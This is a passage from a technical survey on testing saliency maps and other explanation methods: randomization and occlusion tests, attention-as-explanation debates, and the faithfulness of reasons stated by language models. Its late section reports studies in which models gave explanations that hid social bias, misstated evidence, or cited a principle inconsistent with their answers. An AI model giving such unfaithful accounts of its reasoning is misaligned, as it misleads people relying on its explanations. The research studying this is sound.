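where σ₁₂ is the covariance between the maps and d is a small constant. Assume that the covariance isn't negative. The product is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and its size is at most d / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d), which is close to 0. Random numbers drawn without regard to the image or the network have zero covariance with any map. The test counts low similarity as good, so these numbers do as well as any method can.

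Other scores have the same problem. The rank correlation between unrelated maps is 0. If the tester uses the mean squared difference between scaled maps, where larger is better, unrelated maps with means of zero score 2, which is again the best value under the same assumption.

Real saliency maps are partly noise, which lowers their similarity scores. Suppose a method's maps for a trained and a randomized network have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise with three times the maps' variance to both, the correlation falls to 0.8 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.2. The noisier method seems far more sensitive to the weights, although it differs only in the added noise.

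This matters most for the gradient, which fluctuates much like noise in deep ReLU networks. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the mean squared difference was close to 2 for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They find this suspicious, but a noise-free method that depended strongly on the weights could get the same value.

A tester can detect a map of random numbers by running the method twice on the same network and image, because the two maps will differ. This check doesn't work for the gradient, which is the same every time. To measure the gradient's noise, the tester has to change the image very slightly and see how much the map changes.

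Binder and colleagues accept the 2018 paper's main idea that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect. If one method ends at an SSIM of 0.1 and another at 0.3, that difference is not a reason to prefer the first.

Rankings also depend on the choice of score. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports three scores for maps of VGG-16 before and after randomization of its last three layers:

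| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM | HOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolutional network | 0.999 | 0.481 | 0.985 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.716 | 0.365 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.584 | 0.303 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.353 | 0.188 |

The deconvolutional network is more sensitive to the weights than DeepLIFT according to SSIM, but less sensitive according to the other two scores, by which it hardly responds at all. Someone who reported only SSIM would therefore miss that the other scores reverse the ranking.

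### What stays the same when the top is random

After a few steps of cascading randomization, the upper layers are random, but the lower ones still detect the edges, textures and object parts they learned. Binder and colleagues write such a network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the trained lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. If φ does not depend on a pixel, then neither does f, whatever the weights in g. A correct map must give that pixel zero attribution both before and after randomization, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

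They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest with five different seeds. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish, a hat and a flagstick stood out with every seed. A map computed directly from the activations at layer 12 already had much of this pattern.

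Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of units has activations at least K times as large as those of another group, and a unit in the next layer combines both groups with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / γ), with γ = √(number of weak units / number of strong units)

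For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this probability is about 3%. With ten times as many weak units as strong ones, it is about 10%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities for three trained networks and found them rather low. The theorem covers only a single unit, so the evidence that it extends to whole networks comes from experiments like the one with VGG-16.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output, so part of the signal bypasses the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones. Since the network had changed little, a correct explanation should have changed little too. They used LRP to separate the skip connection's contribution to the map from the layer's, and found that the skip connection's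 part stayed practically the same.

These arguments show that a faithful method doesn't have to reach a similarity of zero while some layers are still trained, but they don't justify a map that stays identical when the last layer is random. Hedström and colleagues found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 categories, once one end layer was random. With a random last layer, the network still detects a dog's ears, but they count randomly for or against "husky". In the two-unit network, random top weights reversed the sign of the first input's gradient but did not change guided backpropagation's scaled map. The trained lower layer explains which inputs can matter, but not why the map's sign stayed the same.

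Binder and colleagues suggest starting the randomization at the input instead, which destroys the learned features first. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Every method's maps changed more when randomization began at the input, and the gaps between methods shrank. Even the maps from guided backpropagation and from LRP with positive contributions only, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

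Guided backpropagation sends its signal through the early layers, so its map is bound to change when those layers are randomized. A test that starts at the input can therefore confirm that a map depends on some of the weights, but it can't detect a method whose map doesn't depend on the last layer. Testers need to randomize in both orders, or at least run a separate test with only the last layer randomized.

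### Why good occlusion scores don't settle the matter

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test disagreed. Besides the weight test, they ran an occlusion test, which hides the parts of a photograph where the map is brightest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In each photograph, they swapped the 30 regions with the highest attributions, one after another, for patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the important regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

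The occlusion result is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions the network relies on, but it doesn't show that the map depends on the category being explained. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method that highlights the strongest features will usually highlight the object whose label is being explained. Covering those features will lower the network's confidence even if the method would produce the same map for any other category.

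Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the network answers "cat". Covering the left half lowers the probability of "cat", so a method that marks both animals equally brightly for every category would still score better on the occlusion test than a noisy gradient map. But its map wouldn't show why the network chose "cat". A good occlusion score for one category therefore doesn't contradict the finding of Sixt and colleagues that several methods draw nearly the same map for two categories.

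*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, tests the two questions separately. One test uses random weights, and the other measures the SSIM between the maps for the target category and a different one. The study warns that a category common to both comparisons can dominate the two maps and make them look alike, so high similarity in the second test doesn't always mean the method is flawed.

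Occlusion scores also have faults. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, a random map scored better than Integrated Gradients on the same network (3.570 against 4.838) on Selectivity, a test of this general kind in which lower is better. Neither type of test can therefore be used as a standard for judging the other.

*qZACH-ViT* found a similar conflict in an image transformer for medical pictures. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, was the best practical method for finding patches whose removal affected the output. But after full randomization, its maps still had a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the originals, although the order of the patches had changed. The study therefore treats the method's good removal scores with caution.

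### Pictures with only one object

If an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so their saliency maps could be similar and both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task has distorted the weight test in this way, and that ImageNet photographs with one centred object have the same problem.

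They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four parts: the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the saliency map S. The image and the model both affect the map. The task affects the model, because the model learns the task, and it affects the image, because the tester takes images from the same task. This creates an indirect connection between model and map:

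M ← T → X → S

Such a connection is called a back-door path, and it can make one thing seem to have more or less influence on another than it really has. The usual remedy is to look at each task separately and then average. For an image x, Yona and Greenfeld define the effect of training as

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random network. The 2018 experiments used only natural tasks such as naming the digit. The formula calls for other tasks that could have included the same image.

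The graph is less convincing than the practical point behind it. In the weight test, the researcher keeps the image fixed and replaces the weights, so nothing confounds the comparison for that task. But a result for one task may not hold for another, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reject a method altogether.

Their experiments use tasks for which a trained network should look at something other than the most obvious object:

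- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a digit with a probability of one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with an accuracy of 99%. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the object that the network had to name.
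- **Paired photographs.** They placed two small photographs together, one from a group including espresso and acorns and one from a group including baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the item from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. For an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one without training on the pairs covered both.

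Guided backpropagation passes in all three cases. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation and may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They judged the maps by eye, but they knew which object mattered because they had designed the tasks.

Their results show that guided backpropagation depends on the model, but they don't rule out that it ignores the category. In the paired photographs, the network never had to recognize a baboon, so its convolutional layers could have learned to filter baboons out. Guided backpropagation shows what these layers let through, so it would highlight the espresso even if it ignored the last layer. In the experiment with added shapes, each question had its own network, so the convolutional layers could differ there too.

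A stricter version would train one network to recognize both espresso and baboons, show it the two together, and compare its maps for the two categories. Sixt and colleagues ran a similar test on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and LRP restricted to positive contributions failed it.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues developed two new versions of the weight test to deal with noise, similarity scores and layer order. The first, Smooth MPRT (from "model parameter randomisation test"), makes N slightly noisy copies of the image and averages the maps before comparing them:

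q = similarity( (1/N)·Σeᵢ , (1/N)·Σêᵢ )

Here eᵢ and êᵢ are the trained and randomized networks' maps for the i-th copy. Averaging removes much of the noise that would lower the similarity. The results changed steeply up to 50 copies and little after that, so the recommended value is N = 50.

On ImageNet photographs, smoothing strongly raised the SSIM for the gradient and SmoothGrad, which means they did worse. It barely affected guided backpropagation and LRP with positive contributions only. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This supports the objection about noise, but around nine tenths of the gap remained, so noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

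The smoothed test needs 50 times as many maps. It also makes the gradient hard to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies of the input. And if users will be shown the unsmoothed map, the test evaluates a different map from the one they will use.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, avoids similarity scores. It compares the complexity ξ of one map from the trained network with that of one map from the fully random network:

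q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Complexity here is the histogram entropy from the section on complexity, computed with 100 bins. If the entropy rises from 4 to 5, the result is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive result, because a random network's output is more uncertain and its explanation should be less orderly. This test requires only two maps per image and doesn't require choosing a layer order.

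The entropy test can miss a change in what a map highlights, because a histogram doesn't include positions. If a map highlights a dog before randomization and a lamp of the same size and brightness afterwards, its entropy is the same and the result is 0. A result near 0 therefore doesn't prove that the map doesn't depend on the model's weights. The result can also vary with the size of the objects and the number of histogram bins.

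Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of a completely random map, even when all the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random attributions scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them. All ten methods passed in the basic sense that they responded to randomization to some extent.

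The researchers also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give steady scores and rankings after a tiny change to the image or the weights, and different ones after a disruptive change. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for 16 settings: four combinations of network and dataset, each tested with four groups of saliency methods.

| Test | Mean reliability | Settings in which it was the most reliable |
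|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.62 | 7 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.65 | 9 |

The new versions are only slightly better, and in many settings the differences are within the margin of error. All three tests are far from perfectly reliable.

### How recent papers use the test

The weight test has become a standard measurement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it under fidelity and allows any suitable similarity score. Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers can use different scores.

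*What Pixels Are Enough?* ran the strictest version of the test on its saliency method, randomizing every parameter. Each new value came from a distribution suited to the parameter's role, so the random network resembled a normal untrained network. The resulting maps had an ordinary correlation of 0.278 and a cosine similarity of 0.357 with the originals, and the selected regions overlapped by 4.2% of their combined area. Readers can't tell how far the overlap is from chance without knowing the size of the regions, even though it looks like the most impressive of the three figures. Two unrelated regions that each cover 8% of a photograph would overlap by about the same amount.

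*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applies the cascade to driving software. For a network that steers, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 once all the weights were random. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the weights and attributes the remaining similarity to the layout of the input. That explanation is plausible, but comparing several random networks with each other would have tested it. For another network, the random maps were almost constant, which left nothing to rank, so the paper reports the correlation as undefined instead of counting the result as a pass.

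*Playing the Network Backward* compares its distances between backward calculations with the value for pairs of random networks, because even two fully random networks share some short routes and so stay below the maximum of 1. It also reports almost no correlation, image by image, between changes in the calculation and changes in the map (at most 0.19 in absolute value).

A test result may apply only to the combination of model and explanation method tested. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much saliency maps of chest X-rays changed during the last stage of training. They used 2,430 images that three networks classified correctly before and after that stage. The table shows the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means the highlighted regions are identical.

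| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations according to one method, and DenseNet201 according to the other. Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should name the method in any claim about stability or check the claim with several methods. The same caution applies to the weight test, although their experiment didn't involve random weights. Guided backpropagation's results in that test have varied with the network and the task. Their background section repeats the claim that guided backpropagation works as an edge detector independent of the model's parameters, but the corrected experiments of 2020 don't support it.

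### A protocol for running the test

Testers should make these decisions before they compute any maps:

1. **Question.** Write down what the map is supposed to explain. "Why a husky and not a wolf?" requires a map that depends on the last layer and on the category. "Which parts of the picture reach the upper layers?" doesn't.
2. **Map.** Fix the network, the method, the baseline, the input multiplier and the treatment of signs. Test the picture that users will see as well as the signed attributions behind it.
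3. **Scores.** Choose a rank correlation and a score that takes account of position, such as SSIM. Leave out pixels whose attribution is zero by construction, and scale maps by their root mean square for the comparison.

They should then run the following comparisons on the same images:

4. **Noise.** Compare the trained network's maps for an image and for slightly noisy copies of it.
5. **Reference level.** Create at least five random networks. Compare their maps with each other and with the image.
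6. **Weights.** Randomize only the last layer, then continue the cascade down to the input. Run a second cascade from the input upwards. Check the network's accuracy at each stage.
7. **Category.** Using one trained network and images with two different objects, compare the maps for the two categories.

The report should give every score next to its reference level, with the number of images and seeds and the spread across them. It should include randomly chosen pictures and limit its verdict to the network, method and task in the test. The most common patterns have these readings:

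| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Random networks' maps resemble each other and the image | The image shapes much of the map |
| The map stays the same when only the last layer is random | The map can't explain the choice between categories |
| Slight noise in the image changes the map as much as random weights do | The low similarity may be due to noise |
| Some similarity remains while the lower layers are still trained | A faithful map could behave this way |
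| The maps for two different objects are nearly identical | The method is probably insensitive to the category |
| Random weights change the map far more than noise does, and the two categories' maps differ | The method passes for this network and task, but the map may still be inaccurate |

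## Running the tests on text classifiers

The protocol needs some changes for text. There is no image whose outlines a method could trace, and each token's embedding has several hundred attributions, which software has to combine into one number. How it combines them can matter as much as the choice of method.

### One number per word

Most software uses either the sum of a token's attributions a₁, a₂, … or their L2 norm:

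sum = Σⱼ aⱼ

L2 norm = √(Σⱼ aⱼ²)

Suppose each word's embedding has only three numbers. The attributions for "fantastic" are 1.0, −0.4 and −0.2, and those for "movie" are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. "Movie" matters more if we take the sum (0.5 against 0.4), but "fantastic" matters much more if we take the L2 norm (1.10 against 0.30). The norm is never negative, so unlike the sum, it can't show whether a word counted against the category.

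### BERT with random weights and shuffled labels

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran both randomization tests on text. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients. They computed each map with and without the input multiplier and summed over the embedding dimension. The cascading test randomized the classification layer first, then BERT's twelve encoder layers from top to bottom, with ten random draws at each stage.

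For both versions, the median cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation with the original map were close to zero. The distance between the maps jumped as soon as the first layer was random, and from that point on the colours of the words looked arbitrary. In the label test, a BERT trained on shuffled labels also produced clearly different highlights.

On images, the multiplier had kept the object visible. To see why it does less here, suppose the gradient consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The sum for a word with embedding x and baseline x′ then has a typical size of

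σ · ‖x − x′‖

The multiplier therefore affects a word's attribution only through the length of x − x′. For the pixels of a handwritten digit, this length is mostly 0 or about 1. If the lengths for six words lie between 1.3 and 1.5, the multiplier changes their typical attributions by at most 15% relative to each other. Kokhlikyan and colleagues similarly argue that embeddings lack the strong patterns of images and that positive and negative values cancel in the sum.

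The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because cosine similarity and the Spearman correlation both used signed values here. On images, the signed Spearman correlation was also near zero with and without the multiplier. If the multiplier had kept the scores of the same words large and only their signs had become random, the cosine similarity would still have been near zero. Repeating the test with absolute values would show whether this happened.

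L2 norms are never negative, so their cosine similarity can stay too high, as it did for image maps without negative values. For example, the word scores (4, 1, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 2) rank the words in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.67. Testers who use norms should therefore rely on rank correlations.

The main results also come from a single sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and a second analysis averages over only ten. Rank correlations vary a lot by chance when a text is short. For two unrelated rankings of n words, their standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six words and 0.07 for a 179-word review. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did find a wider spread for text than for images. The experiment is good evidence that these maps depend on BERT's weights, but it tests only one family of methods, on one network and very few sentences.

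### The diagnostic study of 2020

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared more methods on more networks. They used BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. They scored each method on five properties:

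- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- how well the attributions predict the network's confidence
- the fall in performance as the highest-scoring words are masked, from 0% to 100% of the text
- whether networks with similar activations get similar explanations of the same text
- whether texts with similar activations get similar explanations from the same network

The fourth property is similar to the weight randomization test, but graded. The researchers took five trained networks and five with random weights, measured how much the activations differed between each pair, and checked whether the explanations differed more when the activations did. A method could do well on this test simply because its attributions, like the activations, have a different overall size in an untrained network.

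The table gives the mean of the five properties for BERT, scaled so that higher is better.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
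| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Guided backpropagation, averaged | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |

A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and task, and LIME came first in two. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based explanations were the best choice overall.

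Averaging a word's attributions over its embedding dimensions ranks words in the same order as summing them. Gradient times input did badly when averaged, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that summed attributions respond to random weights. A map can therefore pass the randomization test but still be poor at finding the words that matter. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, but that doesn't explain why the averaged plain gradient did well. It may have done well because common software drops the plain gradient's signs before averaging, so positive and negative values don't cancel.

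Guided backpropagation did about as well as the gradient when both used the L2 norm. This makes sense because the two methods differ only at ReLUs, and BERT has none.

The means also mix faithfulness with plausibility. On film reviews, random scores had a mean of 0.517, higher than the means for occlusion and sampled Shapley values, so a method with a mean of 0.5 on that task does not beat random scores.

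### Newer comparisons and a biased measure

Later studies moved to larger language models, which predict the next token of a text and can serve as classifiers if the prompt asks for a label. Masking words works poorly with these models because the effect partly reflects how strange the masked text is. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured this with an instruction-trained version of the model Gemma. Masking made between 86% and 98% of news texts less probable under the model than 99% of the originals. When a language model instead replaced the highest-scoring words with fluent alternatives, only 4% to 7% of texts became that improbable.

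It then counted how often the replacements changed the classifier's answer. On SST-2, ranking words by the size of their gradient changed 61% to 73% of answers, while ranking them by gradient times input changed 31% to 33%. On news topics, the two methods did about equally well, changing 17% to 23%. The advantage seen for gradient size in 2020 therefore held on SST-2 but not on news topics.

Another way to avoid strange texts is to perturb them softly, by keeping each word's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution. Dhaini and colleagues chose soft measures because deleting whole words had given inaccurate results. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures are biased towards methods with higher attributions, which keep more words and so produce an output closer to the original.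 On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for preserving the output. Several gradient methods kept about 20 words and got about 0.087, so random attributions looked better than real explanations.

Huang and Chan remove the bias by raising every attribution to a power α, which they choose so that the test keeps the same share of words for every method. For example, if two words have attributions of 0.81 and 0.09, the test keeps 45% of them on average. With α = 0.5, the attributions become 0.9 and 0.3, and the test keeps 60%.

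Huang and Chan compared nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two free-text datasets. In the corrected test of keeping important words, random scores came last on average for both models, but no method was clearly best. But in the test of removing important words, random scores came first on SST-2 for one model and second for the other. In general, the methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need the surrounding words or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

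This weakens any claim that one method is the most faithful for text. DeepLIFT's lead in the comparison by Dhaini and colleagues came mainly from soft measures, so it may partly reflect how many words each method kept.

### Are attention weights an explanation?

In the classifiers at the centre of the dispute over attention, a recurrent network first turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ, its hidden state. The attention layer assigns the words weights αₜ that add up to 1, and the answer depends only on the weighted sum

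h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

Researchers often coloured words by their attention weights and took the darkest words as the reason for the model's answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice in three ways.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. On seven classification tasks, the mean τ between attention and gradients was only 0.07 to 0.49. In a simpler network whose hidden states each depend on only one word, it was 0.60 to 0.79. They held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so each word's gradient in the simpler network contains its attention weight as a factor, which accounts for part of the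 agreement.

Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states the same. In many texts, this hardly changed the output, even when one word had most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. The weights they found were often close to as different as they could be. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 with both.

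In a recurrent network, each hidden state also contains information about neighbouring words, so different attention weights can give nearly the same weighted sum. For example, if two words have hidden states of 2.0 and 1.9, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of 1.99, and swapping the weights gives 1.91. A large weight on "waste" shows that the network used the hidden state at that position, but not necessarily that it used the word itself.

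Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. The trained network computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. A 179-word film review has 179 weights that can be varied to produce a single number, and unsurprisingly, many combinations work.

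"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four experiments. The first fixed all attention weights to be equal, to see whether the tasks needed attention at all. The second trained eight networks from different random starting weights to measure how much the attention weights normally vary. The third trained an adversary, a complete network rewarded for giving the same answers as the original network with different attention weights. The fourth used each set of weights to guide a simple network that sees every word in isolation.

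The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The best possible score is 1. The adversaries are the ones whose weights served as guides.

| Task | Original | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
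| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those tasks on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Training from different starting weights changed attention little on the short reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding alternative attention weights for those patients is less impressive.

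On the long reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original model, although their attention weights were nearly as different as possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation. But on three of the four tasks, the simple network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original ones, so they conclude that the original weights contain meaningful information about the words.

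The guide experiment shows that the original weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words. An adversary may collect information about the whole review in the hidden state at "was". Its large weight there would then correctly reflect its own computation but be useless to a network that sees only the word "was". The adversary's existence also doesn't prove that the original's weights are unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

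Much of the dispute was therefore about what "explanation" meant. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and they expected a faithful explanation to rule out very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, and that a merely plausible explanation doesn't have to be unique. The original criticism still applies for someone debugging a classifier, because a heatmap of attention weights isn't enough to identify the words that the output depends on.

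Correlations between attention and gradients are weaker evidence because gradients aren't ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found that attribution methods for features inside GPT-2 agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but agreed poorly with the measured effects of changing those features.

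Removing words is a more direct test. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance until the model's answer changed. The answer changed after fewer removals when they ranked words by attention combined with its gradient than by attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova responded differently, asking why anyone should worry about attention when saliency methods exist.

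Recent results with large language models are mixed. In Huang and Chan's comparison, the last layer's attention did about as well as several gradient methods at finding words to keep. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that average attention gives good attributions for some models but not others, and proposes learning how to use attention from the effects of removing words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question still contested. Its experiments redirect 16% to 24% of the attention inside a language model and check whether the output changes as predicted, which tests the connection between attention and output more directly than a correlation does.

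### Reasons that a language model states

A large language model can classify a text and also explain its choice in a sentence. The weight randomization test is useless for such explanations because a language model with random weights writes gibberish, so every explanation would pass. Researchers therefore leave the weights unchanged and change the input.

A simple test inserts a word into the text. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the word. An explanation that repeated the entire text would always mention it, so the test must account for length. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) studies tests of this type and finds that larger models do better. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes whole concepts, such as a patient's symptom or a person's gender, and compares the concepts that affect the answer most with those in the explanation.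 It finds some explanations that hid social bias and others that misstated which medical evidence affected the answer.

Other designs compare the explanation with another source of evidence, and the choice of source limits what they can show:

- *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares the features that a model names with its SHAP values, on financial records. The three models barely beat guessing on average. Their scores for telling the two categories apart were 0.53 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, so there was little sound reasoning to explain.
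- *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares stated reasons with evidence from a simple linear classifier and finds differences between correct and incorrect answers. A match shows that a reason makes sense for the data, but the language model may have used something else.
- *NeuroFaith* (2025) checks whether the concepts in an explanation matter inside the model. One explanation of a contract clause named three concepts, of which two mattered, so it scored 0.67.

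*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, measures whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers. It tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on short descriptions generated from data tables. A typical task was to decide from a patient's profile whether he had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

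The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% correct without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the models don't always answer the same question the same way. For one version of Qwen 3, the gain would be only 77.8% if the predictor always knew the model's most likely answer. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%.

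A sensible explanation might help with predictions even if the model hadn't used it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
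| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent, but a model given only the input and the answer also provides about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the explanations' usefulness therefore comes from a good guess at why anyone would give that answer.

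Some explanations misled the predictors. Across the ten models with published rates, the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model answered that the car should swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

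Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the main source of misleading explanations. When the task was to predict income, changes in education made such explanations more likely (the paper gives the factor as both 1.4 and 1.6), while changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, doubts that any current test suits the reasons a model states for its answers. It argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to how it reached that answer. The advantage of models' own explanations is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim. The paper's other objection, that asking for an explanation can change the answer and lower accuracy, is harder to dismiss. A tester should therefore also run the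 classifier without asking for an explanation and check that its answers stay the same. If they change, the test applies to a different use of the model from the one people rely on.

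## Running the tests on concepts and learned features

The reasoning behind the weight randomization test also applies to explanations that aren't maps. If a method explains a random network as convincingly as a trained one, the quality of its explanations can't come from anything the network has learned. When explanations are made of concepts or learned features, though, a tester can randomize either the model or the explainer, which is the part of the method that finds those concepts or features in the model.

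### A concept as a direction, and random concepts

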